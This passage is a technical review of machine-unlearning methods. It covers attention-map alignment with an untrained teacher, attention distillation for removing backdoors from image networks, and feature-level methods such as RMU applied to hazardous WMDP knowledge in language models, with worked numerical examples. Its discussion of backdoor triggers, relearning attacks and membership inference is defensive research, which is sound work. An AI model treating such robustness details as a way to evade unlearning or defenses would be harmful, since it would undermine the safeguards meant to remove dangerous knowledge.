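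A convolutional layer produces $C$ channels, each a grid of activations over positions in the image. If $F_i(x)$ is the grid for channel $i$, the attention map is

$$A(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F_i(x)|^q$$

with the power taken separately at each position. Wang and colleagues use $q=2$. They scale the teacher's map $A_T$ and the student's map $A_S$ to unit length before comparing them:

$$d(x)=\left\|\frac{A_T(x)}{\|A_T(x)\|_2}-\frac{A_S(x)}{\|A_S(x)\|_2}\right\|_2,\qquad L_A=\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}d(x)$$

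Here is an example with two channels and four positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, channel 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Teacher, channel 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Teacher's map** | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Student, channel 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Student, channel 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Student's map** | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For instance, the teacher's map has the value $2^2+2^2=8$ at position 3. Both maps have length $\sqrt{67}$, or about 8.19. Scaled to unit length, they become (0.12, 0.12, 0.98, 0.12) and (0.98, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12). They differ by about 0.855 at both positions 1 and 3, so the distance is $\sqrt{2\times0.855^2}$, or about 1.21. The largest possible distance is $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, because a map has no negative entries. With $q=1$ the same activations would give a distance of 0.97, because a higher power gives more weight to the positions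 with the strongest activations.

Doubling every activation in the student doesn't change this distance, because the scaling cancels the doubling. The distance also doesn't depend on how activity is distributed across channels. For example, a student with channels (1, 1, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 2, 0) has the same map as the teacher, (1, 1, 8, 1), although its features are different.

The lost channel information matters most at the end of a network. A ResNet averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions and passes those averages to the readout. In the example, the averages are 1 and 0.75 for the teacher but 1.25 and 0.5 for the student, so the readout can give different answers even though the two maps are identical. The map of an earlier layer captures more of what the rest of the network depends on, because later convolutions still use the positions. The formula refers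 to a single layer, and Wang and colleagues do not specify which layer they used or whether they summed over several.

Their formulas also average the alignment loss over the forget set but sum each of the other two losses. With a batch of 128 images, the size they used for CIFAR-10, following the formulas literally would give alignment only 1/128 of the influence that equal weights suggest. Averaging all three losses would avoid the problem.

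### Keeping the student from collapsing

The hard loss has no lower limit, since $\ell$ grows without end as the label's probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues therefore replace it with a bounded version:

$$L_H=\sum_{x\in D_f}\max\big(0,\;B-\ell(x)\big)$$

Once $\ell(x)$ reaches $B$, that example no longer affects the student's updates. $B$ was set to 15 after accuracy fell to 12 percent without a bound. A loss of 15 still means that the student gives the label a probability of only about three in ten million, compared with one in ten for a student that matches a teacher that gives every class equal probability.

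They also lower the learning rate, because large steps can carry the student too far before the bound takes effect. A rate of 0.005 gave the best balance between forgetting and accuracy. As another safeguard, they add the penalty $\lambda\|\omega-\omega_o\|^2$ to the loss, where $\omega$ is the student's current weights and $\omega_o$ is its weights before unlearning. This keeps the student near the original model, but too large a $\lambda$ also preserves the backdoor. They set $\lambda$ to 0.4.

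The last safeguard is recovery training. The server sends the unlearned model to the users, who test it on their own data. The user with the worst result trains it further and returns it, and the process repeats until performance reaches a set minimum. Apart from ordinary federated training, this is the only step that uses retained data. If a system that includes recovery training remains accurate, the alignment term may have contributed little to that accuracy.

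### Two discrepancies in the pseudocode

In Wang and colleagues' pseudocode (Algorithm 1), each user carries out the unlearning on their own device, but in the main text, the server collects the forget data and does the unlearning. The difference affects privacy, because the server version requires users to upload the data they want deleted.

The pseudocode also updates the teacher's weights at every step and returns the teacher as the unlearned model, leaving the student unchanged. Running it as written would do the opposite of unlearning. The hard loss depends only on the student, so it would not affect the teacher. For a fixed student, the distillation loss is smallest when the teacher gives all its probability to the student's top class. The teacher, an untrained network, would therefore learn the original model's answers on the forget set.

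This is almost certainly a slip, since the text and the diagram both describe training the student. In *Goldfish*, the student starts from $\omega_0$, and the pseudocode correctly updates it. In the new method, the teacher has those weights, so the update line may have been carried over unchanged.

### From attention transfer to backdoor removal

The map and the distance come from Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, who used them to train small image networks with help from larger ones. They assumed that the size of a hidden unit's activation indicates its importance for an image. The maps they examined gave this some support, since high values tended to coincide with the object in the picture, more so in more accurate networks, and strong networks had peaks that weak ones lacked. In a face recognition network, the middle layers responded most around the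 eyes, nose and lips, while the top layers responded to the whole face.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained student networks to minimise the ordinary classification loss plus the distance between the student's and teacher's attention maps at several layers. On CIFAR-10, adding this distance reduced one small network's error from 8.77 to 7.93 percent, while matching the teacher's full activations instead reduced it to 8.51 percent. Maps built from absolute activations raised to the power of 1, 2 or 4 gave errors between 7.93 and 8.09 percent, and they chose squares for simplicity. The student benefited because the teacher was better at the task, with an error of 6.31 percent.

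*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) used the same distance to remove backdoors. A defender usually has no clean version of the model to act as a teacher (*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, 2024), so Li, Lyu and colleagues made a teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored network on 5 percent of the clean training images. They then trained the original backdoored network, the student, on the same images to predict their labels and to match the teacher's attention maps after each of three groups of layers.

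In the backdoored network, the attention maps for an image with a trigger concentrated on the trigger. After this training, the deepest map hardly responded there. Across six attacks, the training reduced the average backdoor success rate from 99 to 7 percent, while fine-tuning alone reduced it to 37 percent. The training also lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.5 to 80.8 percent.

Later work found that the benefit varies. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with its own versions of the six attacks. Fine-tuning alone left an average attack success rate of 6.3 percent, and adding the map distance lowered it only to 5.7 percent. The paper's own method also matches the distances between maps in different layers of the same network, and it uses a learned comparison of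 every student layer with every teacher layer. This method, again using a teacher fine-tuned on clean images, lowered the rate to 2.4 percent.

In *Redeem Myself*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2023) purified a backdoored network without a separate teacher, using self-attention distillation on a few clean images. Wang and colleagues cite this work as the inspiration for their loss. In *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use a related method in which the deepest part of a network acts as the teacher for its shallower parts. They attach a temporary classifier to each shallower part and train it on clean, labelled images, while pulling that part's attention map towards the deepest part's. Average backdoor success fell from nearly 100 percent to 4.5 percent, compared with 49 percent for the method of Li and colleagues in the same tests.

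In *SPFL*, a federated version by Liu, He and colleagues (2023), honest users purify a model locally and use its trusted past features to supervise the training of the global model.

The unlearning method keeps the formula from this line of work but changes almost everything around it:

| Method | Teacher | Images used for alignment | Loss on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagoruyko and Komodakis | A stronger trained network | Ordinary training images | Lowers error |
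| Li and colleagues | The backdoored network after fine-tuning on clean images | A small clean set | Lowers error |
| Xia and colleagues | The backdoored network after fine-tuning on clean images | A small clean set | Lowers error |
| Zhang and colleagues | The deepest part of the same network | A small clean set, later also unlabelled images | Lowers error |
| Wang and colleagues | An untrained network | The forget set | Raises error |

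### What changes with an untrained teacher

Experiments suggest that a weak teacher can reduce the student's accuracy. Li and colleagues trained several teachers from scratch on 5 percent of the clean data, and these reached accuracies of 61 to 65 percent. The backdoor success rate fell below 5 percent with every teacher, but the student's clean accuracy also fell, from 86 percent to between 75 and 79 percent, compared with 81 percent when the teacher was fine-tuned. They concluded that an incompetent teacher "misleads the student network into learning flawed features".

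Accuracy fell further when Xia and colleagues ran the same method with weak teachers. The students started at 82 percent, and each ended two to three points below its teacher, which scored between 62 and 69 percent. All these students were still learning correct labels from clean images. An untrained teacher on a ten-class task would score about 10 percent, and the unlearning method replaces the correct-label loss with one that penalises correct labels.

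Li and colleagues also found that the student came to resemble its teacher more the longer it trained. Their student would then have picked up what remained of the backdoor, which they avoided by stopping after about five passes. With an untrained teacher, longer training would pull the student's maps towards those of a network that has learned nothing.

A map from an untrained network can still indicate roughly where an object is, although Wang and colleagues describe the teacher's maps as "knowledge-free". Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, summed the last-layer channels of a randomly initialised ResNet-50 and drew a box around the positions with above-average values. The box located the object correctly in 48.2 percent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 51.9 percent for a trained network. These figures overstate how well the method locates objects, because many pictures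 contain one large object and a box around the whole picture would also succeed fairly often. Cao and Wu's explanation is that objects tend to have more texture than backgrounds, and that smooth regions are more likely to produce zeros as they pass through many layers.

An untrained teacher could therefore disturb the student's maps less than expected, because both networks may respond most strongly to the same broad region. But Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that strong networks' maps have peaks on telling details that weak networks' maps lack, and alignment with an untrained network would tend to flatten those peaks. Cao and Wu also used a deep network and large images, while the unlearning experiments used smaller networks and images at most 64 pixels wide.

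### Does the alignment term preserve features or change them?

Wang and colleagues argue that, to protect accuracy and robustness, changes to the intermediate layers "should be kept minimal". Their alignment term does not directly serve this aim, because the teacher is untrained. The distance between its attention maps and the student's is already positive at the start, so reducing it moves the student's maps away from their original state. If the teacher were the original model, the distance would start at zero and the term would penalise any change to the maps. The method instead favours small changes through its weight penalty and low learning rate.

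Alignment applied only to the forget set can still affect other images, because the same filters process all images. A change that flattens the attention map for a forgotten cat image can also alter the features of cat images that the model should keep. The loss contains no term that measures this side effect.

The alignment term could still limit damage. It gives the student's hidden layers a fixed target, which the hard loss does not, since it only pushes the student away from the correct label. In the group's own test, accuracy was much higher with the term than without it, although removing it also raised the weight on the hard loss from 0.33 to 0.5. The teacher also has the same weights the student had before its original training, so its maps may be closer to the student's than those of an unrelated random network would be.

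The case for an untrained teacher is strongest when the forget set contains backdoored images. The student's maps are probably concentrated on the trigger, which the teacher has never learned to associate with a class. Matching the teacher could spread the student's response over the rest of the image. The effect is uncertain, though, because many triggers are small, high-contrast patterns, and an untrained network may also respond strongly to them if Cao and Wu are right about texture.

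Untrained maps also don't resemble the maps that retraining would produce. A network retrained without the backdoored images would ignore the trigger and respond to the object with fully trained features. Probe experiments by Gao and colleagues showed that a network retrained without a whole class still has useful features for that class. In both cases, a student that matched the untrained maps perfectly would have removed more than retraining does.

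A loss that compared the student with the original model on retained images would match the stated aim more closely. However, it would require the retained data that Wang and colleagues set out to do without, and only the other losses would apply to the forget set.

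## How else can a model's hidden features be held in place while it forgets?

Wang and colleagues compare the model's attention maps with those of an untrained teacher, and only on the forget set. Other methods work on the features themselves and usually treat the retain and forget sets differently. They either hold the retain set's features at their original values or just keep training on the correct labels. They move the forget set's features towards a new target, which may be the average retained feature, a random point, the features of unseen images, or the directions that retained features already occupy.

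### Moving forgotten features to the average

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning on Pre-trained Models by Residual Feature Alignment Using LoRA*, freeze the original weights and train a small correction beside them. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune large models. If a layer has the weight matrix $W$ and receives the input $x_{k-1}$, its new output is

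$$x_k = Wx_{k-1} + BAx_{k-1}$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, but at the rank of 8 that Qin and colleagues use, $B$ and $A$ together have only 8,192. $B$ starts at zero, so the student begins as an exact copy of the original model. After training, adding $BA$ to $W$ leaves a model that runs as fast as before.

The correction $\Delta_k = BAx_{k-1}$ has a different target for each set. On retained data the target is zero, which leaves the old feature unchanged. On forgotten data it is the average retained feature $\bar x_k$ minus the old feature. Summed over layers, the loss is

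$$L_{\text{inter}}=\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x\in D_r}\sum_k\|\Delta_k\|+\frac{\beta}{N_f}\sum_{x\in D_f}\sum_k\|\Delta_k-(\bar x_k-Wx_{k-1})\|$$

Suppose a forgotten image has the old feature (4, 0) and the average retained feature is (1, 1). The correction's target is then (−3, 1), which moves the feature to (1, 1). A second forgotten image with the old feature (0, 2) has the target (1, −1), which also moves its feature to (1, 1). Perfect training would therefore give every forgotten image the same feature.

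A second loss does the same at the output. Its targets are the correct labels for retained images and, for forgotten images, the model's average prediction on retained images. A weight $\gamma$ balances the feature loss and the output loss.

Qin and colleagues prefer the average to a random target because the same weights process both the forgotten and the retained data. Moving forgotten features far away would probably shift retained features too, whereas the average lies among features the network already produces. This is plausible, but they support it only with a diagram, and their ablations do not compare the two targets.

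Retraining also wouldn't place most forgotten features at the average. A model retrained without one photograph of a cat would still give that photograph much the same features as other photographs of cats.

They also describe a teacher–student version, in which the student matches the original model's features directly. This version is stricter than the first, although they present it as the same loss in a form that is easier to program. In the first version, each layer's loss penalises only what that layer adds, so if an early layer shifts a retained feature slightly, later layers pass the shift on without further penalty. Comparing the student's features with the original model's penalises the accumulated shift, but it requires running a second network.

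### Did the corrections hold the features in place?

In the main tests, Qin and colleagues removed data from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. After they removed randomly chosen images, the student classified 97.66 percent of them correctly, compared with 96.88 percent for the retrained model and 82.81 percent for the incompetent-teacher method. These percentages are consistent with a forget set of 128 images, in which case the student and the retrained model would differ by one image. When they removed a whole class, the student classified none of that class's test images correctly and scored 95.52 percent on the other classes, compared with 95.89 percent for the retrained model.

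The good match on random images depends on stopping early. After a second pass through the data, accuracy on the forget set fell to 90.62 percent, six points below the retrained model's. Raising $\gamma$ also lowered it. A target that erases the image's class should produce both drops.

Membership inference shows the same contrast. The attack's score on individually forgotten images was 0.89, close to the retrained model's 0.86, but on a forgotten class it was zero, compared with 0.33 after retraining. Qin and colleagues count the zero as a success, although it is below the retrained model's score.

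A test on a larger language model was less favourable. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on WMDP, a dataset about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and then removed the chemistry part. They measured perplexity on that part, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. It was 2.31 for the original model and 2.54 for the retrained one. Their method reached 2.37, about a quarter of the way from the original to the retrained model. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone, with no forgetting step, reached 2.38.

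In the random-image test, the retained images' features ended up 1.35 away from the original model's, compared with 0.95 for the incompetent-teacher method and 0.85 for SCRUB, even though neither of those methods has a loss on features. Qin and colleagues see the larger distance as an advantage because the retrained model's was 1.65. But two models can be equally far from the original in different directions. In a separate class-removal test, unlearning brought the student's features on retained images no closer to the retrained model's than the original's were, with both at a distance of 2.32.

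The method did better in text generation with a small GPT-2 model. On retained text, the distance between the student's features and the retrained model's was 0.29, compared with 0.86 for SCRUB and 33.27 for the incompetent teacher.

Changing $\gamma$ comes closest to testing the alignment term itself. A higher value kept the features closer to the original model's but hardly affected accuracy on clean retained or test images. Qin and colleagues conclude that the feature loss and the output loss can partly replace each other.

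Their other ablations vary the form of the correction. PiSSA, which initializes the low-rank matrices from the main components of $W$, moved retained features less than LoRA did (0.75 against 1.13) but left accuracy on the forgotten class at 1.12 percent, compared with 0.50 percent for LoRA. DoRA, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, forgot about as well as LoRA but moved retained features by 3.10. Correcting only the deep layers worked as well as correcting every layer. Across the image and text tasks, total training time was 14 percent of the time needed for retraining, a saving of 86 percent rather than the 94 percent Qin and colleagues state.

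### An average target without changing the network

*Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a small function $f$ that transforms the last hidden layer's features before they reach the readout. For a retained feature $z_r$, the loss is $\tfrac12\|z_r-f(z_r)\|^2$, which penalizes any change. For a forgotten feature $z_f$, the loss is the average of $\tfrac12\|z_j-f(z_f)\|^2$ over features $z_j$ from the whole dataset.

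Almudévar and Ortega say that the forgetting loss makes forgotten features indistinguishable from the general population. The algebra suggests otherwise. With $\bar z$ for the average of the $B$ reference features,

$$\frac1B\sum_j\|z_j-f(z_f)\|^2=\|\bar z-f(z_f)\|^2+\frac1B\sum_j\|z_j-\bar z\|^2$$

The last term does not depend on $f$, so the loss is lowest when every forgotten feature equals the average. Features clustered at one point are easy to tell apart from a spread-out population.

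Another version of the method needs no retained data. It uses the readout's weight vector for each class in place of that class's features, relying on neural collapse, a pattern in which the two align.

Because the network does not change, anyone who holds the weights can remove $f$ and recover the original model. If $f$ is linear, a developer can multiply it into the readout, which gives the kind of readout-only unlearning that passed the output tests of Gao and colleagues with every feature intact. This may be acceptable when outsiders can only query the model, but it offers no protection once they have the weights.

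In Dolgova and colleagues' flower experiment, this method scored about four points below the original model. If they trained the new readout on the transformed features, the transformation discarded something useful.

### Moving forgotten features to a random point

For language models, a common choice is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a 2024 method that uses a random target at a single layer $\ell$. With $h_\ell$ for the student's features, $h^0_\ell$ for the original model's, and an average over the tokens in each text, its loss is

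$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\|h_\ell(x)-c\,u\|^2+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\|h_\ell(x)-h^0_\ell(x)\|^2$$

Here $u$ is a random direction of length 1, fixed before training, and the target lies a distance $c$ along it. If $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10, the target is (6, 8). The forgotten feature (4, 0) is 8.2 away from that point but 3.2 away from the average (1, 1) in the earlier example. According to Dang and colleagues, the entries of $u$ come from the range between 0 and 1. Because none is negative, two vectors with many entries drawn this way tend to point in similar directions, typically with a cosine of about 0.75.

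*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that the gradient flows back from layer $\ell$ to a chosen set of trainable layers. If those layers are all at or below $\ell$, holding the features at $\ell$ in place is enough in principle, because the layers above are unchanged and a retained text whose features match the original model's exactly will produce the same output. In practice the match is approximate, and the loss enforces it only on the retained texts used in training, so the model can still answer ordinary questions incorrectly when they contain words from the forget set.

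Several variants change the target but keep the retain term:

- Adaptive RMU sets $c$ according to the length of the forgotten features, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes.
- Random Steering Vector, which Dang and colleagues tested, adds a random vector to each old feature instead of replacing it. If the added vector is the same for every input, subtracting it would recover all the old features.
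- *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) moves the features mainly along dimensions that matter for the forget set.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) removes the main directions, along which features vary most, and applies the forgetting loss only to what remains. According to the paper, further training easily reverses changes along the main directions. "Robust" in the title means resistant to relearning.

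### Making forgotten features look unseen

Sepahvand and colleagues' method, SURE, avoids choosing a point by comparing the forget set with an equally large set of images that the model never trained on. A small two-layer network, the domain classifier, learns to predict which set a feature vector came from. The main network learns to produce features on which that classifier fails.

Training does both at once through gradient reversal. Let $L_d$ be the domain classifier's error and $L_y$ the ordinary classification loss on the retain set. The domain classifier updates its weights to lower $L_d$. The feature layers, with weights $\theta_f$ and learning rate $\mu$, update as

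$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right)$$

The minus sign inside the brackets makes them raise the domain classifier's error while lowering the classification error. If the two sets of features become indistinguishable, the domain classifier can do no better than guess.

This matches the distributions of features rather than individual images. Suppose two forgotten images have the features (4, 0) and (0, 4), and two unseen images have (0, 4) and (4, 0). The two sets are already identical, so no features need to change. A forgotten image of a cat can keep the features of a cat, as it would after retraining, and only the signs that the model was trained on that particular image have to be removed. This is a weakness when the goal is to forget a whole class. The original model also groups together unseen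 images of a class it was trained on, so matching their features would not by itself erase the class.

On CIFAR-10, the gap between SURE's accuracy and the retrained model's was 1.0 point on the forget set and 0.34 on test images, compared with 2 and 1.26 points for SCRUB. These figures come from each method's best pass through the data. Averaged over the best five passes, the forget-set gap grew to 2.52 points for SURE and 3.88 for SCRUB, while for random-label training it grew from 4.2 to 14.64. A user who cannot compare every pass with a retrained model would probably get results closer to the averages.

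They also ran membership inference attacks that use the features. An attacker with access to the weights collects feature vectors and classifies each new one by its nearest neighbours. One attack is trained to separate forgotten images from test images. The other is trained to separate training images from test images and is then applied to the forgotten ones. SURE's results were the closest to the retrained model's on both attacks, but the forget set had only ten images, so a single image changes the accuracy on that set by ten percentage points.

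Methods whose next-to-last-layer weights were closer to the retrained model's also tended to have smaller gaps in accuracy and in the feature attack. The researchers first reordered the neurons to make the weights comparable. This result supports using the retrained model's features as the goal, but it is a correlation across a handful of methods. L1-sparse had the closest weights, though it has no loss on features and fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty on weight size. It also roughly tied with SURE at removing mislabelled images, with a test error of 22.2 percent compared with SURE's 22.8 percent. SURE was slower when the forgotten images came from all classes, because the domain classifier needed more updates.

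### Moving forgotten features into retained directions

In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, Seo, Kim and Han (2024) first trained a ResNet-18 on nine CIFAR-10 classes and plotted its features for images from the tenth, which it had not seen. These features were scattered among the nine known classes, mostly near the classes the images resembled. When the network was trained on all ten classes, the tenth formed its own cluster. Unlearning a class should therefore break up its cluster and scatter its features among the remaining classes.

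Their measure of this is *dimensional alignment*. Put the forgotten images' features in the columns of a matrix $F_f$, and let the columns of $U$ be the main directions of the retained features. Then

$$\mathrm{DA}=\frac{\|F_fF_f^{\top}UU^{\top}\|_F}{\|F_fF_f^{\top}\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For a single forgotten feature, this is the share of its length that lies in the retained directions. If retained features vary only along the first axis and the forgotten feature is (3, 4), DA is 3/5, or 0.6. Moving the feature to (3, 0) raises DA to 1.

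On CIFAR-10, DA was 0.34 for the original model and 0.79 for the retrained one. The retrained model's DA was also higher on the three other tasks, by 0.14 to 0.36.

The unlearning method MUDA trains the forgotten features to raise DA and adds a *self-distillation loss* at the output. For each forgotten image, the target is the student's prediction with the forgotten class set to zero and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.7 for the forgotten class and 0.2 and 0.1 for two others become 0, 0.67 and 0.33. The two remaining classes keep their ratio, so the image moves towards the remaining classes that the model already treats as most similar. This is closer to how a retrained model behaves than equal probabilities would be.

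As printed, the loss is the KL divergence from the student's prediction to this target. This divergence is infinite whenever the student gives the forgotten class any probability. Reversing the order fixes this and makes the divergence $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the forgotten class's probability. In the example, the divergence is then about 1.2.

MUDA alternates these forgetting passes with ordinary training passes on retained images, using only as many retained images as there are forgotten ones. The DA loss sends no gradient through the retained features, so it does not directly change them. They can still change because the weights are shared and no term ties the features to their original values.

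On CIFAR-10, a linear probe scored 66.4 percent on the forgotten class after MUDA, compared with 65.4 after retraining and 92.9 on the original model. On the retained classes, it scored 92.3 percent after MUDA and 92.1 after retraining. The match was worse on CIFAR-100, where the probe scored 50.8 percent on the retrained model but only 37.0 after MUDA, so MUDA removed more than retraining does. NegGrad, which only raises the loss on the forget set, was much closer to retraining, at 52.0 percent.

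Seo and colleagues also trained students with each loss separately on CIFAR-10:

| Forgetting loss | DA | Probe, forgotten class | Probe, retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature loss only | 0.76 | 69.6 | 91.3 |
| Output loss only | 0.67 | 71.1 | 92.3 |
| Both | 0.79 | 66.4 | 92.3 |
| Retrained model | 0.79 | 65.4 | 92.1 |

Each loss alone moved the score on the forgotten class most of the way from the original model's to the retrained model's, and the feature loss came slightly closer. Adding the feature loss to the output loss closed nearly all of the remaining gap and did not affect the retained classes. In this test, feature alignment improved forgetting but did not repair any damage from the output loss.

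*Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* uses similar geometry to limit side effects in language models. It trains a LoRA correction whose output must be at right angles to the directions that retained features occupy. This approach can be consistent with MUDA, although it sounds like the opposite. In the two-axis example, the correction (0, −4) is at right angles to the retained direction and moves (3, 4) to (3, 0), where DA is highest.

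### Does holding features in place preserve what should go?

The original model learned its features from the forget set as well as the retain set. A student that keeps those features may also keep the forgotten knowledge, even if its outputs no longer show it. Xiao et al. (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, describe a related failure called "pseudo-convergence", in which the outputs resemble a retrained model's but traces of the forgotten data remain. Their attack, which exploits these traces, was up to 1.9 times as accurate as earlier attacks at detecting forgotten classes, but only up to 1.12 times as accurate for individual examples.

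Residual feature alignment and RMU address the objection by preserving features only on retained inputs and replacing them on forgotten ones. This works if the network represents the two kinds of input differently. It fails when a forgotten cat and a retained cat have nearly the same features, because one loss trains the student to keep features that the other trains it to change. Old knowledge can also survive in the weights, as the Korean relearning experiments showed. Qin and colleagues did not test how fast their students relearn.

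This risk is smaller for SURE and MUDA, because neither holds retained features at their original values. Both methods still start from the original weights, so evidence is needed that the knowledge is gone. Both papers provide some by running attacks or probes on the features and comparing the results with those from a retrained model.

Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, take the objection furthest by pushing forgotten features away from the original model's at several depths of the network. They add a small branch at each depth, train the branches to classify retained images, and raise the cosine similarity between forgotten and retained features. They describe this as spreading forgotten images among retained ones. But their loss sums the similarities over all pairs, so it depends only on the average retained feature, and its target is much the same as Qin and colleagues'.

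They removed 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a ResNet-50. They then measured how similar each model's features were to the original's on the forgotten images, with 100 meaning identical. A second score measured leftover information about the forgotten classes, with the original model at 1 and the retrained model at 0.

| Model | Similarity to original | Leftover information | Test accuracy, retained classes |
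|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 86.19 | 0 | 77.62 |
| DELETE | 97.19 | 0.726 | 77.24 |
| SCRUB | 52.60 | 0.702 | 65.68 |
| Erase at the Core | 38.68 | 0.051 | 73.84 |

DELETE, an output-based distillation method, fits the objection because its features stayed close to the original model's and kept much of the information. But the retrained model's features were also 86 percent similar to the original's, so similarity alone does not show that forgetting failed. SCRUB's features moved much further from the original's than the retrained model's did, yet kept about as much information as DELETE's. Erase at the Core removed nearly all of the information, but its features also moved far further than the retrained model's, and it lost almost four points of accuracy on the retained classes. Distance from the original model is therefore a poor guide to how much a student has forgotten.

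Dolgova and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that one model can keep both useful and unwanted features. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the forgotten examples affected the weights and subtracts that effect, left the features very close to the original model's and was the only method that nearly matched the original on flowers. They also trained a new readout for each model on the retain set and half of the forget set. On the full forget set, the influence-unlearned model grouped with the original, apart from the models produced by other methods. They take this as a sign that forgotten behaviour is easy to recover when a model's features stay close to the original's.

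Holding features in place can also stop the student from gaining features it should, as in the artificial dataset with the shortcut. Raising the loss on the forget set eventually produces the right balance of features on that dataset, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

### What the tests measured

| Method | Retain set held to | Forget set moved towards | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
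| Residual feature alignment | Original features | Average retained feature | Accuracy, feature distance, membership inference |
| Representation Unlearning | Original features | Average feature of all data | Forgetting, accuracy, cost |
| RMU | Original features at one layer | A random point | Retain-robustness, in tests by Dang and colleagues |
| SURE | Correct labels | Features of unseen images | Accuracy, membership inference from outputs and features |
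| MUDA | Correct labels | Directions of retained features | Accuracy, probes, backdoor success |
| Erase at the Core | Correct labels | Average retained feature, at several depths | Accuracy, feature similarity, leftover information, transfer |

These tests of the image classifiers measure accuracy, privacy and forgetting, but not resistance to adversarial or corrupted images. Qin and colleagues include a section on robustness, but they vary only the learning rate there. Sepahvand and colleagues claim robustness against attackers who read the features.

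MUDA's backdoor result comes closest to a test of robustness. MUDA cut the backdoor success rate from 99.5 to 8.3 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for retraining and 57.9 percent for SCRUB, and kept 91.2 percent accuracy on clean images. But the backdoored images were the forget set, so the success rate again measures forgetting. Seo and colleagues also trained two students that differed only in whether they used the feature loss, as a direct test of robustness requires. They compared the students on probes and dimensional alignment, but did not report attacking either with altered images.

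## Which distance, normalisation and layers should be used?

An alignment loss needs a measure of how far the student's activations are from the teacher's. Every measure except the simplest ignores some kinds of change, so one measure can show a change in the student when another shows none.

Let $F_T$ and $F_S$ be the teacher's and student's activations at one layer for one image, each flattened into a vector. Let $A_T$ and $A_S$ be their attention maps, which sum powers of the activations over the channels. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares features across a set of images, let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' features, with one row per image and each column's mean subtracted.

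| Measure | Formula | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw squared error | $\lVert F_T-F_S\rVert_2^2$ | None |
| Map distance | $\left\lVert \frac{A_T}{\lVert A_T\rVert_2}-\frac{A_S}{\lVert A_S\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$ | Uniform scaling, reordering of channels, some movement of activity between channels |
| Cosine distance | $1-\frac{F_T\cdot F_S}{\lVert F_T\rVert_2\lVert F_S\rVert_2}$ | Uniform scaling |
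| Linear CKA | $\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$ | Uniform scaling, reordering and rotation of features, adding the same vector to every image's features |

The first three are zero for a perfect match, while CKA is a similarity and equals 1. The teacher from the attention map example has the channels (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 0). Four possible students compare with it as follows:

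| Student | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Raw squared error | Map distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's activations tripled | 3, 0, 6, 3 | 0, 3, 6, 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's channels swapped | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Activity at position 2 in the other channel | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Peak at position 1 instead of 3 | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 12 | 1.21 | 0.55 |

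The tripled copy is the worst match by raw squared error, far worse than the student whose strongest response is in the wrong place. The first three students all match perfectly by map distance.

### When should scale count?

Ignoring scale helps when a loss covers several layers. If every activation is off by 0.1, a layer with 16,000 activations adds 160 to the raw squared error and a layer with 4,000 adds 40. If one layer's activations are also ten times larger than another's, the same relative error adds a hundred times as much. Scaling each map to unit length makes the layers' errors comparable. Zagoruyko and Komodakis stress that this normalisation is important for training the student successfully.

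But a change of scale can also change what the model does. Suppose a forgotten image's features in the last hidden layer shrink to a tenth of their size while the readout, which has no bias terms, stays the same. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the top class's probability falls from 87 to 40 percent. The features still point the same way, so the cosine distance is zero. Accuracy doesn't change either, because the top class is the same, but a membership inference attack based on confidence might detect the difference. Scale is also part of the target in RMU, which moves forgotten features a set distance along a random direction.

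A compromise is to divide the raw squared error by the teacher's squared length, which is 11 in the example. The tripled copy then scores 4, the student with the misplaced peak scores 1.09, and a copy shrunk to a tenth scores 0.81. The division makes layers of different sizes comparable without hiding a change in the student's magnitude.

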